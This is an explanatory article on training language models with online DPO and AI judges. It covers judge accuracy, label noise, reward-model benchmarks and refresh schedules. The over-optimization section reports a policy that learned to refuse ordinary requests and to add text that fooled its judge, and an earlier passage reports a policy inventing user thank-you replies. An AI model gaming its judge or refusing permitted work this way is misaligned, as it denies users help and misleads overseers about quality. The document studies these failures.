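Some judges only check whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. If all four responses to a prompt are right, or all four are wrong, they can't form a preference pair, so the prompt is usually skipped. *BEACON* does this in its comparison runs when all 16 reward scores are identical.

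If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that K samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

With four samples, the chance of getting both right and wrong responses is about 88% for a prompt that the policy gets right half the time. It falls to 19% when the policy is right one time in 20, and to 4% when it is right 99 times in 100. Skipping prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong therefore shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, and the team still spends compute on the responses it throws away. Sampling 16 responses instead of four raises the 19% to 56%, so extra samples are most useful on hard prompts.

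Exact ties are rare with a reward model, but near-ties like B and C are common. The judge's small score differences aren't random, so they can push the policy in a consistent direction, whereas labelling near-ties by a coin toss would at first only add noise. If the judge scores longer answers slightly higher, for example, thousands of near-ties will make the policy wordier. This is one reason to set a minimum gap and drop the pairs below it. Another is that Xiao and colleagues got poor results from narrow gaps.

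### Where the method comes from

In February 2024, Guo and colleagues published a method called *online AI feedback*, in which a prompted language model judges the policy's own responses at every training step. Other researchers had already used reward models to label a policy's responses, but this method has no reward model. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 that they used, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR task) and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

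Human raters compared the best online DPO policy with the best offline one and scored each from 1 to 5:

| Task | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Online versions of two related losses, IPO and SLiC, also beat their offline versions on TL;DR, with win rates of 65% and 71%. The online policies wrote longer answers, which raters tend to like, but online DPO still scored higher among summaries of similar length.

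During training on TL;DR, the offline policy's win rate dropped sharply at about step 3,500. By then, it had trained on 448,000 pairs, counting repeats, and Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The online policy's win rate kept rising but overtook the offline policy's only after step 4,000, so a team limited to a short run might have found fixed data just as good.

Asking the judge to prefer "helpful and short" responses cut their average length from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for "very short" ones cut it to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, just above the starting model's 3.19. Early on, the policy also began to add an imaginary reply in which the user thanked it for its help. Instructing the judge to count such additions as unhelpful fixed this.

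### How much of the gain came from the judge

In the comparison, the online policy trained on fresh responses labeled by PaLM 2-L, while the offline policy trained on older responses labeled by people. The online policy's advantage could therefore come from the responses, the labels or both.

Guo and colleagues' own tests with smaller judges suggest that the labels mattered a great deal. On TL;DR, with another Google model, Gemini Pro, as evaluator, the online policy beat the offline one in these shares of comparisons:

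| Judge during training | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

When the judge was no bigger than the policy, offline training on fixed human labels did better than online training. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the online policy 3.41 for quality and the offline one 3.46. On helpfulness, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with the smaller XS model as its judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time. Fresh responses can evidently make up for a weak judge on some tasks but not others.

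Tang and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their methods used the same relabelled pairs, and online training still generally performed better. Fresh responses therefore seem to help in themselves, but Guo and colleagues' headline figures probably overstate the benefit for a team that has no stronger model to use as a judge.

A policy can win most comparisons and still lose general ability. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured both win rates and general abilities. With a weak reward model as judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. The drop was smaller with stronger judges. A team should therefore run a few standard benchmarks during training, whatever the win rate.

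### Which pairs to label when people are the judges

Guo and colleagues saw clear changes in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which took 256,000 labelled samples. Few teams could pay people to label that many. If people do the judging, it makes sense to show them only the pairs the model will learn most from.

Oh and colleagues tested a way of choosing these pairs that first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap in the policy's own implicit reward (the log-ratios in the DPO loss). Random pairs gave equal or better win rates, and the selection made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. Selection did help Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on harmlessness, where some runs with random pairs lost much of the model's general ability while runs with selected pairs stayed stable.

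Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different measure of uncertainty in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using a far larger reward model in place of a human rater. The Gemma model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A second reward model, which kept learning from the rater's choices, had 100 small networks attached, each estimating how likely the rater was to prefer one response to another. The rater then judged the pair on which the 100 estimates differed most.

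In one example, the prompt was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched RLHF trained on 200,000 pairs from the starting model. The 1,000-fold saving in labels projected at a million labels is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. The simulated rater that supplied the labels also did the final scoring, so the test doesn't show how the method handles inconsistent human raters or a gap between the rater's preferences and real quality.

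The labels train the reward model, and the reward model's scores train the policy, largely on best-against-worst pairs that the rater never saw, so the method isn't online DPO. A version that updated the policy directly from the labels improved somewhat on offline RLHF but performed much worse than the version with a reward model. Oh and colleagues measured the policy's uncertainty about its own wording, while Asghari and colleagues measured the reward model's uncertainty about the rater's preferences, so the two experiments on selection don't conflict. Reward-model uncertainty looks more promising for a team with a small budget for human labels, though it takes more engineering.

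### What the loop can't find

The judge ranks only what the policy writes. Suppose the company introduced a free repair service last month, after the model's training data ended. A person judging the responses would prefer one that mentioned the service, but none of the four does, so the best of them wins anyway. More rounds won't help, because the model never learned about the service. Someone has to put it in the prompt or supply a response that mentions it. More generally, Zhao and colleagues say that text from outside can show a model behaviour it wouldn't yet produce reliably, while the model's own text is better for correcting what it already does.

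Suppose the model writes a certain kind of good response only once in 1,000 attempts. Sixteen samples for one prompt have about a 1.6% chance of including it, but across 5,000 similar prompts it would appear about 80 times, and each appearance can make the next more likely. Online generation can therefore amplify a rare habit that applies to many prompts, but it is much worse at finding an unusual answer that only one prompt requires.

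Samples also tend to become more alike as training goes on, because each update moves probability from rejected responses towards chosen ones. Once the policy writes the same kind of answer 99% of the time, four samples will all be of that kind in 96% of cases, and the judge can compare only their details.

The simplest countermeasures are a higher sampling temperature and more samples. Researchers have also tried *exploration bonuses*, extra terms in the training loss that favour responses the policy has seldom generated. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes several, including XPO, which rewards responses outside the starting model's usual range, and COPO, which counts how often similar responses have appeared. In theory, such a bonus can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Kim and colleagues note that XPO's data requirement depends on how well the best possible sampling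 would cover good responses, rather than on how well the starting model covers them.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind some of these bonuses. In the form they analysed, the bonus is the best achievable value of reward minus the KL penalty. They proved that under the usual KL penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. Under some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration by favouring responses that the reference model already writes often. Practical versions have worked because their code departs from the theory.

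The replacement bonus lowers the probability of responses that the reference model writes often. It is applied only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't work against the chosen ones. In ordinary chat, the gains were small. On Llama-3-8B, the win rate over the starting model rose from 73.1% with plain iterative DPO to between 74.3% and 75.0%, depending on the version of the bonus. The variety of wording in the responses hardly changed.

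The bonus helped more where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues removed from a set of maths problems those that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained each policy on the remaining 12,000, then gave it 16 attempts at problems from three benchmarks. Plain DPO solved an average of 56.9% at least once, and the best version with a bonus solved 62.8%. The judge could reliably recognise a rare success because the answers were checkable, but a reward model may score an unusual response wrongly.

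*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the exploration bonus from the comparisons already collected and makes it larger for kinds of response that they cover poorly. It reports improvements over other online methods. Such a bonus can only make the policy try more of what it can already write, so it doesn't add facts to the model.

### Software

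A team can run the loop with TRL, a widely used open-source library from the company Hugging Face, instead of writing it themselves. TRL's online DPO trainer accepts either a pairwise judge or a reward model, and switching between them takes a few lines of code, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The trainer can also penalise responses that reach the length limit without finishing, because a reward model may give an incomplete answer a high score.

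As of September 2026, Hugging Face still classes this trainer as experimental, so its code may change between versions. The library also has an XPO trainer, which adds an exploration bonus. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists DPO, reward modelling and two other online methods, GRPO and RLOO, among the stable trainers. GRPO and RLOO score a group of responses instead of forming pairs, and raise the probability of responses that score above the group's average. With these methods too, a group with identical scores provides no training signal.

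A team that wants to use DPO with only stable code can train in rounds, saving each round's preference pairs to a file and running the ordinary DPO trainer on it. The model no longer generates fresh responses at every training step, but people can read the file before each training run to check whether the judge has started to reward the wrong thing.

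## What the judge must get right

### Where the judge gets its information

Online generation supplies new responses, but any new information about which ones are better has to come from the judge. A reward model trained on the team's own 5,000 pairs adds no human judgments beyond those pairs. A downloaded reward model reflects the preferences of people who labelled a different set of pairs, often a much larger one. A prompted language model draws on its own training and on the guidelines in the prompt. Human raters add new judgments, but they cost the most per pair.

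A downloaded reward model may reliably rank polite answers to refund requests above rude ones, but its training didn't cover the company's 30-day limit. A prompted model can apply the limit if the team writes it into the prompt, and a reward model trained on the team's own pairs can learn it if the limit decides which answer is preferred in enough of them.

Zhang and colleagues compared three judges on a task where the preferences of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model served as the ground truth. A separately trained reward model picked the preferred response 82.4% of the time. Gemma-2B did so 52.2% of the time when simply prompted and 68.3% after training as a judge. Policies trained on the reward model's probabilities beat the reference model in 77.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.4% for those trained on prompted Gemma-2B's and 74.8% for those trained on trained Gemma-2B's. These win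 rates rank the judges in the same order as the accuracies but differ much less. Gemma-2B is tiny by current standards, so its 52.2% doesn't show how accurate a large prompted model would be.

### Why a judge trained on the same pairs can help

If a reward model trained on the team's own pairs adds no information, training the policy through it should give the same result as training directly on the pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Both routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same preferences and training finds the best fit each time. This holds however many pairs there are and whatever they cover.

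Their own experiments came out differently. They trained Pythia models, which are small open research models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy with DPO on the human-labelled pairs. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, had the policy write 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Both runs used the same loss, settings and number of updates. GPT-4o, the evaluator, clearly favoured the policy trained through the reward model. A further round with the reward model also improved a policy that had already finished DPO on the human pairs.

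Swamy and colleagues call the second method online, but the policy seems to have generated all its summaries in one batch before the update. A team may therefore get some of this benefit without generating responses at every step.

They also tested some simpler explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from the quantity of generated data. To test whether the reward model had benefited from the variety of models that wrote the human-labelled summaries, they replaced those with summaries from the starting policy alone, labelled by GPT-4o. A further round on top of offline DPO still helped.

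#### Explicit and implicit preference models

Zhang and colleagues call a separate reward model an *explicit* preference model. They call a policy trained with DPO an *implicit* one, because its log-ratios act as rewards. They argue that an explicit model learns more from the same preference pairs.

One experiment compared explicit and implicit reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, using about 4,700 training prompts, close to the size of the team's dataset. Both models started from the same Pythia checkpoint. A larger "golden" reward model replaced human judgment in labelling the pairs and scoring the final policies. The explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the golden model's, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses.

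The difference carried over to training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy:

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO, implicit model as judge | 66.76% |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO, explicit model as judge | 72.69% |

Each figure is the average of the policy's win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses. Using new responses with the implicit judge added 3.5 points to offline DPO, and switching to the explicit judge added another 5.9. In this experiment, switching judges helped more than using new responses.

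Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the output layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the explicit model's last layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response. The implicit model uses the language model's own output layer, with about 103 million parameters, and adds up a log-ratio for every token. The extra freedom makes it easier to fit accidents in the data. Their theorem expresses this as a bound on the average error of the learned preference probabilities, which with probability at least 1 − δ is no more than

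2 × log(|F| / δ) / n

where n is the number of pairs and |F| the number of different preference functions the model can represent. A model that can represent more functions may need more pairs to reach the same error. The theorem assumes a finite number of functions, so it gives the direction of the effect for a real network but no usable figure.

A test with meaningless labels supports the same point. The winner of every training pair was chosen by coin toss, and both kinds of model were trained for three passes. The implicit model memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on genuine pairs rose. The explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. This matters for a team with 5,000 pairs, some of them mislabelled.

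#### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues also found that separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit ones, but they attribute the difference to the task, where judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. Checking a route through a maze, for example, only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging is simpler, a model can learn it from fewer pairs. Optimising against that rule then limits the search to policies that are best for some simple judge, whereas DPO on the pairs has to search among all policies.

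Judging summaries seems simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the extra round with a reward model improved on offline DPO by only about one point. They also replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging by ROUGE-L would in effect require having the reference summary for every post, and anyone who had it could copy it out. The reward model brought no improvement in this second test.

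The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reward model that can't see the reference summary will judge overlap with it poorly, so almost any theory would predict that it doesn't help. These explanations also don't account for the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which the same responses with the same labels worked far less well in a different order. There are probably several causes.

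The advantage didn't depend on having many pairs, which is the most useful result for a team with scarce data. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points, and they expect it to close only with far more data than they had. The gap might be smaller for a task where quality depends on details that are as hard to judge as to write, such as matching one editor's taste in wording.

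### How judge errors reach the policy

Suppose the judge picks the better response with probability a, and its mistakes are random. A correct label pushes the policy in the right direction and a wrong one pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction. The average push, compared with that of a perfect judge, is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

| Judge's accuracy | Average signal | Labels needed to match a perfect judge, roughly |
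|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6 times as many |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 times as many |

The last column is 1 / (2a − 1)², because averaging over n labels reduces random noise only by a factor of √n. Online generation makes it practical to collect the extra labels when the judge is a model, since they require only more computation. Random errors also limit the margin that DPO learns. If 70% of the labels on one kind of pair favour one side, the loss is lowest when the policy gives that side a 70% chance of winning, which is a margin of 0.85. At 55%, the best margin is only 0.2.

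Most errors by a model judge aren't random, however, and more labels only reinforce a consistent mistake such as a preference for long answers.

Choosing the best of K responses makes this worse. In the jacket example, the best answer scored 1.8 and the long-winded one 0.9. If the judge overrated long preambles by one point, the long-winded answer would score 1.9 and win. Suppose the policy writes such a preamble in one response out of ten. The chance that at least one sample has a long preamble is then 34% with four samples and 81% with 16. Drawing more samples therefore raises the chance of getting a very good answer, but also of getting one that the judge overrates.

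If the true quality of responses and the judge's errors both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, picking the top-scoring response selects equally for quality and for judge error. The top-scoring response of 16 is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical response, and the judge overrates it by another 1.25. A perfect judge would have picked a response 1.77 standard deviations better than typical. The policy can learn a habit from the judge's errors only if they have something in common across prompts. For example, if the errors all favor longer responses, the policy learns to write longer.

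In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept response length much more stable. The larger reward model also produced the best style-adjusted results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference on code.

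Swapping the order of the responses corrects most position bias but does not reduce length bias, so the team has to measure length bias against human labels.

### When many of the labels are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also repeated their comparison of offline and iterative DPO after flipping 30% or 45% of the training labels at random. The iterative version used an explicit reward model trained on the same flipped labels. The table gives the average win rates.

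| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.26% | 41.24% | 61.84% | 72.69% |
| 30% | 49.13% | 40.85% | 44.15% | 54.40% |
| 45% | 37.62% | 19.34% | 12.80% | 11.33% |

With clean labels or 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO ended about five to nine points ahead of the offline policy. With 45% flipped, it ended 26 points behind, and each round made it worse. The offline policy then won 52.10% of comparisons against the starting model, so training had barely improved it. The iterative policy won only 16.76%, so training had made it much worse than the starting model.

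The labels in the last row were even poorer than the flip rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues drew the original labels at random from the golden model's preference probabilities, to imitate inconsistent human raters, so about 30% of these "clean" labels already went against the response with the higher golden score. Flipping 45% of the labels left about 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 52%, favouring the better response. The average signal, meaning the share of labels favouring the better response minus the share against it, fell from 0.4 to 0.04.

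With about 4,700 pairs, 52% accuracy gives roughly 190 more correct labels than wrong ones. But about a third of the time, chance alone will cause an irrelevant feature, such as the use of bullet points, to be preferred in at least 70 more pairs than it is rejected, or the reverse. Responses differ in many such features, so the reward model learns a mixture of real preferences and chance patterns.

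Offline DPO trains on those labels one at a time, and most of their effects cancel, which leaves the policy near its starting point. In iterative DPO, the reward model applies the same mixture to every new response. Its predicted probabilities may all be close to 50%, but the usual procedure discards them and treats the top-ranked response as the certain winner. Picking the best and worst of eight responses also selects the ones in which the accidental features are strongest. The next round then starts from a policy that already has more of those features. Zhang and colleagues blame the inaccurate reward model and its hard labels, and found that methods that keep its probabilities performed better.

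Labels that are barely better than random are rare in practice, and the iterative version was still ahead with 30% of labels flipped. The noise level at which it falls behind would also depend on the number of pairs, because a weak signal is easier to detect in a larger dataset. But random flips are a milder error than a change of standard, after which the outdated labels all err in the same direction.

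### Over-optimization

A judge that is accurate at the start of training can still make the policy worse later. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers often call this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

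Early in training, the policy can improve its responses in many easy ways, and the judge recognises most of them. Once the policy has made those improvements, a larger share of any further rise in score comes from the judge's mistakes. The judge also makes mistakes more often as the policy's responses change, which Tang and colleagues saw with their own judge.

The most thorough recent study of judges in training is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge with GRPO, for up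 to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained with a judge that gave its score immediately was severely over-optimized by the end. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard score collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Only the reasoning judges that had learned from the gold standard's most detailed reasoning appeared to solve the problem. Those that had learned from shorter reasoning did less well, and those that had never seen any of it led to over-optimization again. How well a judge agreed with the gold standard beforehand did not predict the outcome:

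| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, immediate score with a checklist for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
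| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two judges whose agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point had opposite effects on the policies.

Liu and colleagues read the responses behind the rising scores and found that the writing hadn't improved. In the case they examined most closely, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusal look correct to a judge. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected did this. Rewriting the gold standard's instructions to guard against it didn't help. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, also preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

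A second model judge is therefore not enough to rule out over-optimization, even if it is larger and comes from another developer. A person who read ten of the responses would have noticed the problem at once. A short trial run wouldn't have shown it, because the gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and only then rose sharply. However, these were long runs with a method that samples constantly, and a team that runs three rounds of DPO optimizes much less against its judge.

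The judge becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the natural remedy is to update it with human labels on recent responses. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model this way continuously. A team that can't afford continuous labeling can stop training earlier or collect a few hundred new labels between rounds.

### What judge benchmarks predict

Most teams choose a downloaded judge by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely used, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five categories, which cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, the judge scores four responses to each prompt and must give the highest score to the only good one. In the sixth, several answers are equally right. If the user asks for a colour of the rainbow,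 for example, a good judge shouldn't score red much higher than green.

Each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. A judge with a 90% chance of ranking the good response above each bad one would get 0.9³, or 73%, of prompts right if its errors were independent. Scores on this benchmark therefore look lower than accuracy on pairs. In the paper's ranking, the best reward model reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on exact instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a prompted judge, reached 79.5%.

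Malik and colleagues then checked whether these benchmark scores predicted how well a reward model picks responses. For 113 reward models, they had the same language model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The quality of the kept responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably train better policies. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm. The policy's average score over nine tasks started at 54.1, and DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced results close to DPO's, and the best did slightly better. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from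 different prompts than those used in training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They advise teams to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

It makes sense that a benchmark predicts how well a judge will work for selection better than how well it will work for training. The responses in selection come from a model that has never adapted to the judge, but training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, which produces responses that a benchmark of ready-made ones doesn't contain.

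Several other studies reach the same conclusion by different means:

- *R-Align* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with two judges that had similar benchmark accuracy. Rewards rose steadily with both, but one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests while the other collapsed.
- *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with seven reward models. Its Arena-Hard score started at 42.31 and ended anywhere between 37.27 and 61.95. Four of the five existing reward models lowered it, although all five roughly doubled the policy's score on AlpacaEval. The two best results came from the paper's own reward models.
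- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings of reward models on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences with the results of PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. They seem to cover only about six reward models, so the exact values mean little.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Malik and colleagues saw smaller differences between decent reward models than *R-Align* did, perhaps because they reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any collapse later in training.

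A benchmark is still an easy way to rule out bad judges, especially if it resembles the task. In *CROCO*, a multilingual study in which live judging did no better than fixed pairs, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) first tested their reward model on a benchmark in 23 languages, where it picked the better response 88.2% of the time. Their second evaluator, which scored 78.9%, measured smaller gains from training than the first, which scored 90.8%. Their conclusions would have depended on which evaluator they chose if they had used only one.

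### Checking a judge on the policy's own responses

A team can learn more about a judge by testing it on a few hundred of the team's own preference pairs than from a benchmark. The test should use responses from the current policy, because a judge that was accurate on last year's pairs may be less accurate on the new model's responses.

1. Draw 200 recent prompts and have the policy answer them with the sampling settings planned for training.
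2. Form one pair per prompt by the same rule as in training, such as the best and worst of four. These pairs include the responses that the judge overrates, which a random sample would mostly miss.
3. Have two people label each pair independently under the current guidelines, without seeing the judge's choice and with the responses in random order.
4. Compute how often the judge agrees with each person and how often the two people agree with each other.

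Suppose the judge agrees with a human rater on 75% of n pairs. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), which is about 6 points with 200 pairs and 2.7 points with 1,000. Two hundred pairs are enough to tell a judge with 75% agreement from one with 60%, but not from one with 72%.

The agreement between the two people shows how much of the shortfall is the judge's fault. If they agree on only 76% of pairs, a judge at 75% is about as consistent with a person as another person is. When raters make random and independent errors, the judge's true accuracy a follows from

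2a − 1 = (2J − 1) / √(2H − 1)

where J is the judge's agreement with a single rater and H the agreement between raters. With J at 75% and H at 80%, a comes to about 82%. The estimate is too high if the judge and the raters share a bias, such as a weakness for confident answers.

The next step is to read the disagreements and look for a pattern. If people chose the longer response in 55% of the pairs and the judge chose it in 75%, the judge has a length bias that may not be visible in the overall agreement rate. The team can then change the judge's instructions, subtract a length penalty from the score, or drop pairs with very different lengths. If the disagreements show no pattern, more samples and a minimum score gap may be enough. If the judge is barely better than chance, training on the human-labelled pairs is safer.

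The team should repeat the test during training, for example after every round. With 200 pairs per test, the margin of error on the difference between two tests is about nine points, so a fall from 75% to 65% is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Each test with two raters takes 400 human comparisons, or 8% of the number the team originally paid for, so the team may want to test more often at the start and when the responses visibly change.

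Checking that the judge agrees with people on the current policy's pairs can't catch every failure. If all the responses have the same fault, as with the refusals that Liu and colleagues found, the judge may still rank them sensibly. The team should also have people compare the latest policy's responses with those of the starting model. If the judge gives the new policy an 80% win rate and people give it 50%, the policy has learned to score well with the judge without producing responses that people prefer, and the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

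## How often the data must be refreshed

A team that trusts its judge still has to decide whether the policy should write new responses at every training step, at longer intervals, or never. The shuffling test by Tang and colleagues suggests that a short delay does little harm.

### What each setting requires

| Refresh | Who writes the responses | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Other models, or people | An ordinary DPO trainer | GPUs for training |
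| Once, before training | The starting model | The same trainer, plus a generation program and a judge | The same GPUs, in turn |
| Every round | The policy at the start of the round | The same, plus a script that repeats the cycle | The same GPUs, in turn |
| Every s steps | A copy of the policy fewer than s steps old | A trainer, generator and judge that exchange responses and weights during training | Usually separate GPUs for generation |
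| Every step | The current policy | The same, with new weights for the generator at every step | Usually separate GPUs, which often wait for each other |

Working in rounds is simple, because generation, judging and training happen one after another. If one stage fails, the team repeats only that stage.

Refreshing the data during training is harder because several models have to run at once. To train an 8-billion-parameter model, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for training and 8 more for generation. The generator, the reference model and the reward model ran as separate processes, and the trainer sent its new weights directly from its GPUs to the generator's.

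A larger s makes generation easier to organise. With 64 prompts per step and s = 1, the generator can answer only 64 prompts before it needs new weights. With s = 100, it can answer 6,400 prompts in any order, spread across as many machines as the team has. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this advantage to a smaller s in one passage, but that seems to be a slip, since they later write that the speed-up grows with s.

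Rounds also suit slow judges. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, used rounds to train a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape. Their judges were programs that predict properties such as solubility, or whether a sequence would fold into the right shape. In each round, the model wrote eight sequences per shape and the programs scored them all before DPO training began. No judge had to run during training, and each could use all the available hardware. A team whose human raters need a week per batch also has little choice but to work in rounds.

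Rounds are short when data is scarce. At 64 prompts per step, one pass over 5,000 prompts takes about 78 steps, so a team that generates new responses after every pass already trains with s ≈ 78.

### One experiment across the whole range

Lanchantin and colleagues compared these settings directly. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it separately for maths and for chat.

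The maths problems came from the NuminaMath dataset and had known answers, which a program used to check each response. The chosen response was a random correct one and the rejected response a random incorrect one. The chat prompts were 1,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, a downloaded reward model, scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

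The table shows accuracy on two maths tests, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard. GPT-4-1106 is an older version of GPT-4.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
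| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | Not run | Not run | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's table of chat results appears to have two column headings the wrong way round. The columns here follow its other table, which repeats some of the same figures, and the type of error margin given for each benchmark.)

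In maths, refreshing every 100 steps (s = 100) worked as well as refreshing at every step (s = 1). The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the differences between s = 100, 10 and 1 are too small to be meaningful. But those errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

In chat, training with s = 10 came close to fully online training on most measures. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as evaluator, where s = 10 scored 43.0 and fully online training scored 50.4, a gap well outside the error margins. With GPT-4-1106 as evaluator, the scores were 59.4 and 60.1, so the larger gap may be specific to GPT-4o.

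The offline runs, which used one batch of pairs from the starting model, improved 56% as much as the online runs on Math500. On AlpacaEval 2, they improved 46% as much with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but only 24% as much with GPT-4o as the judge.

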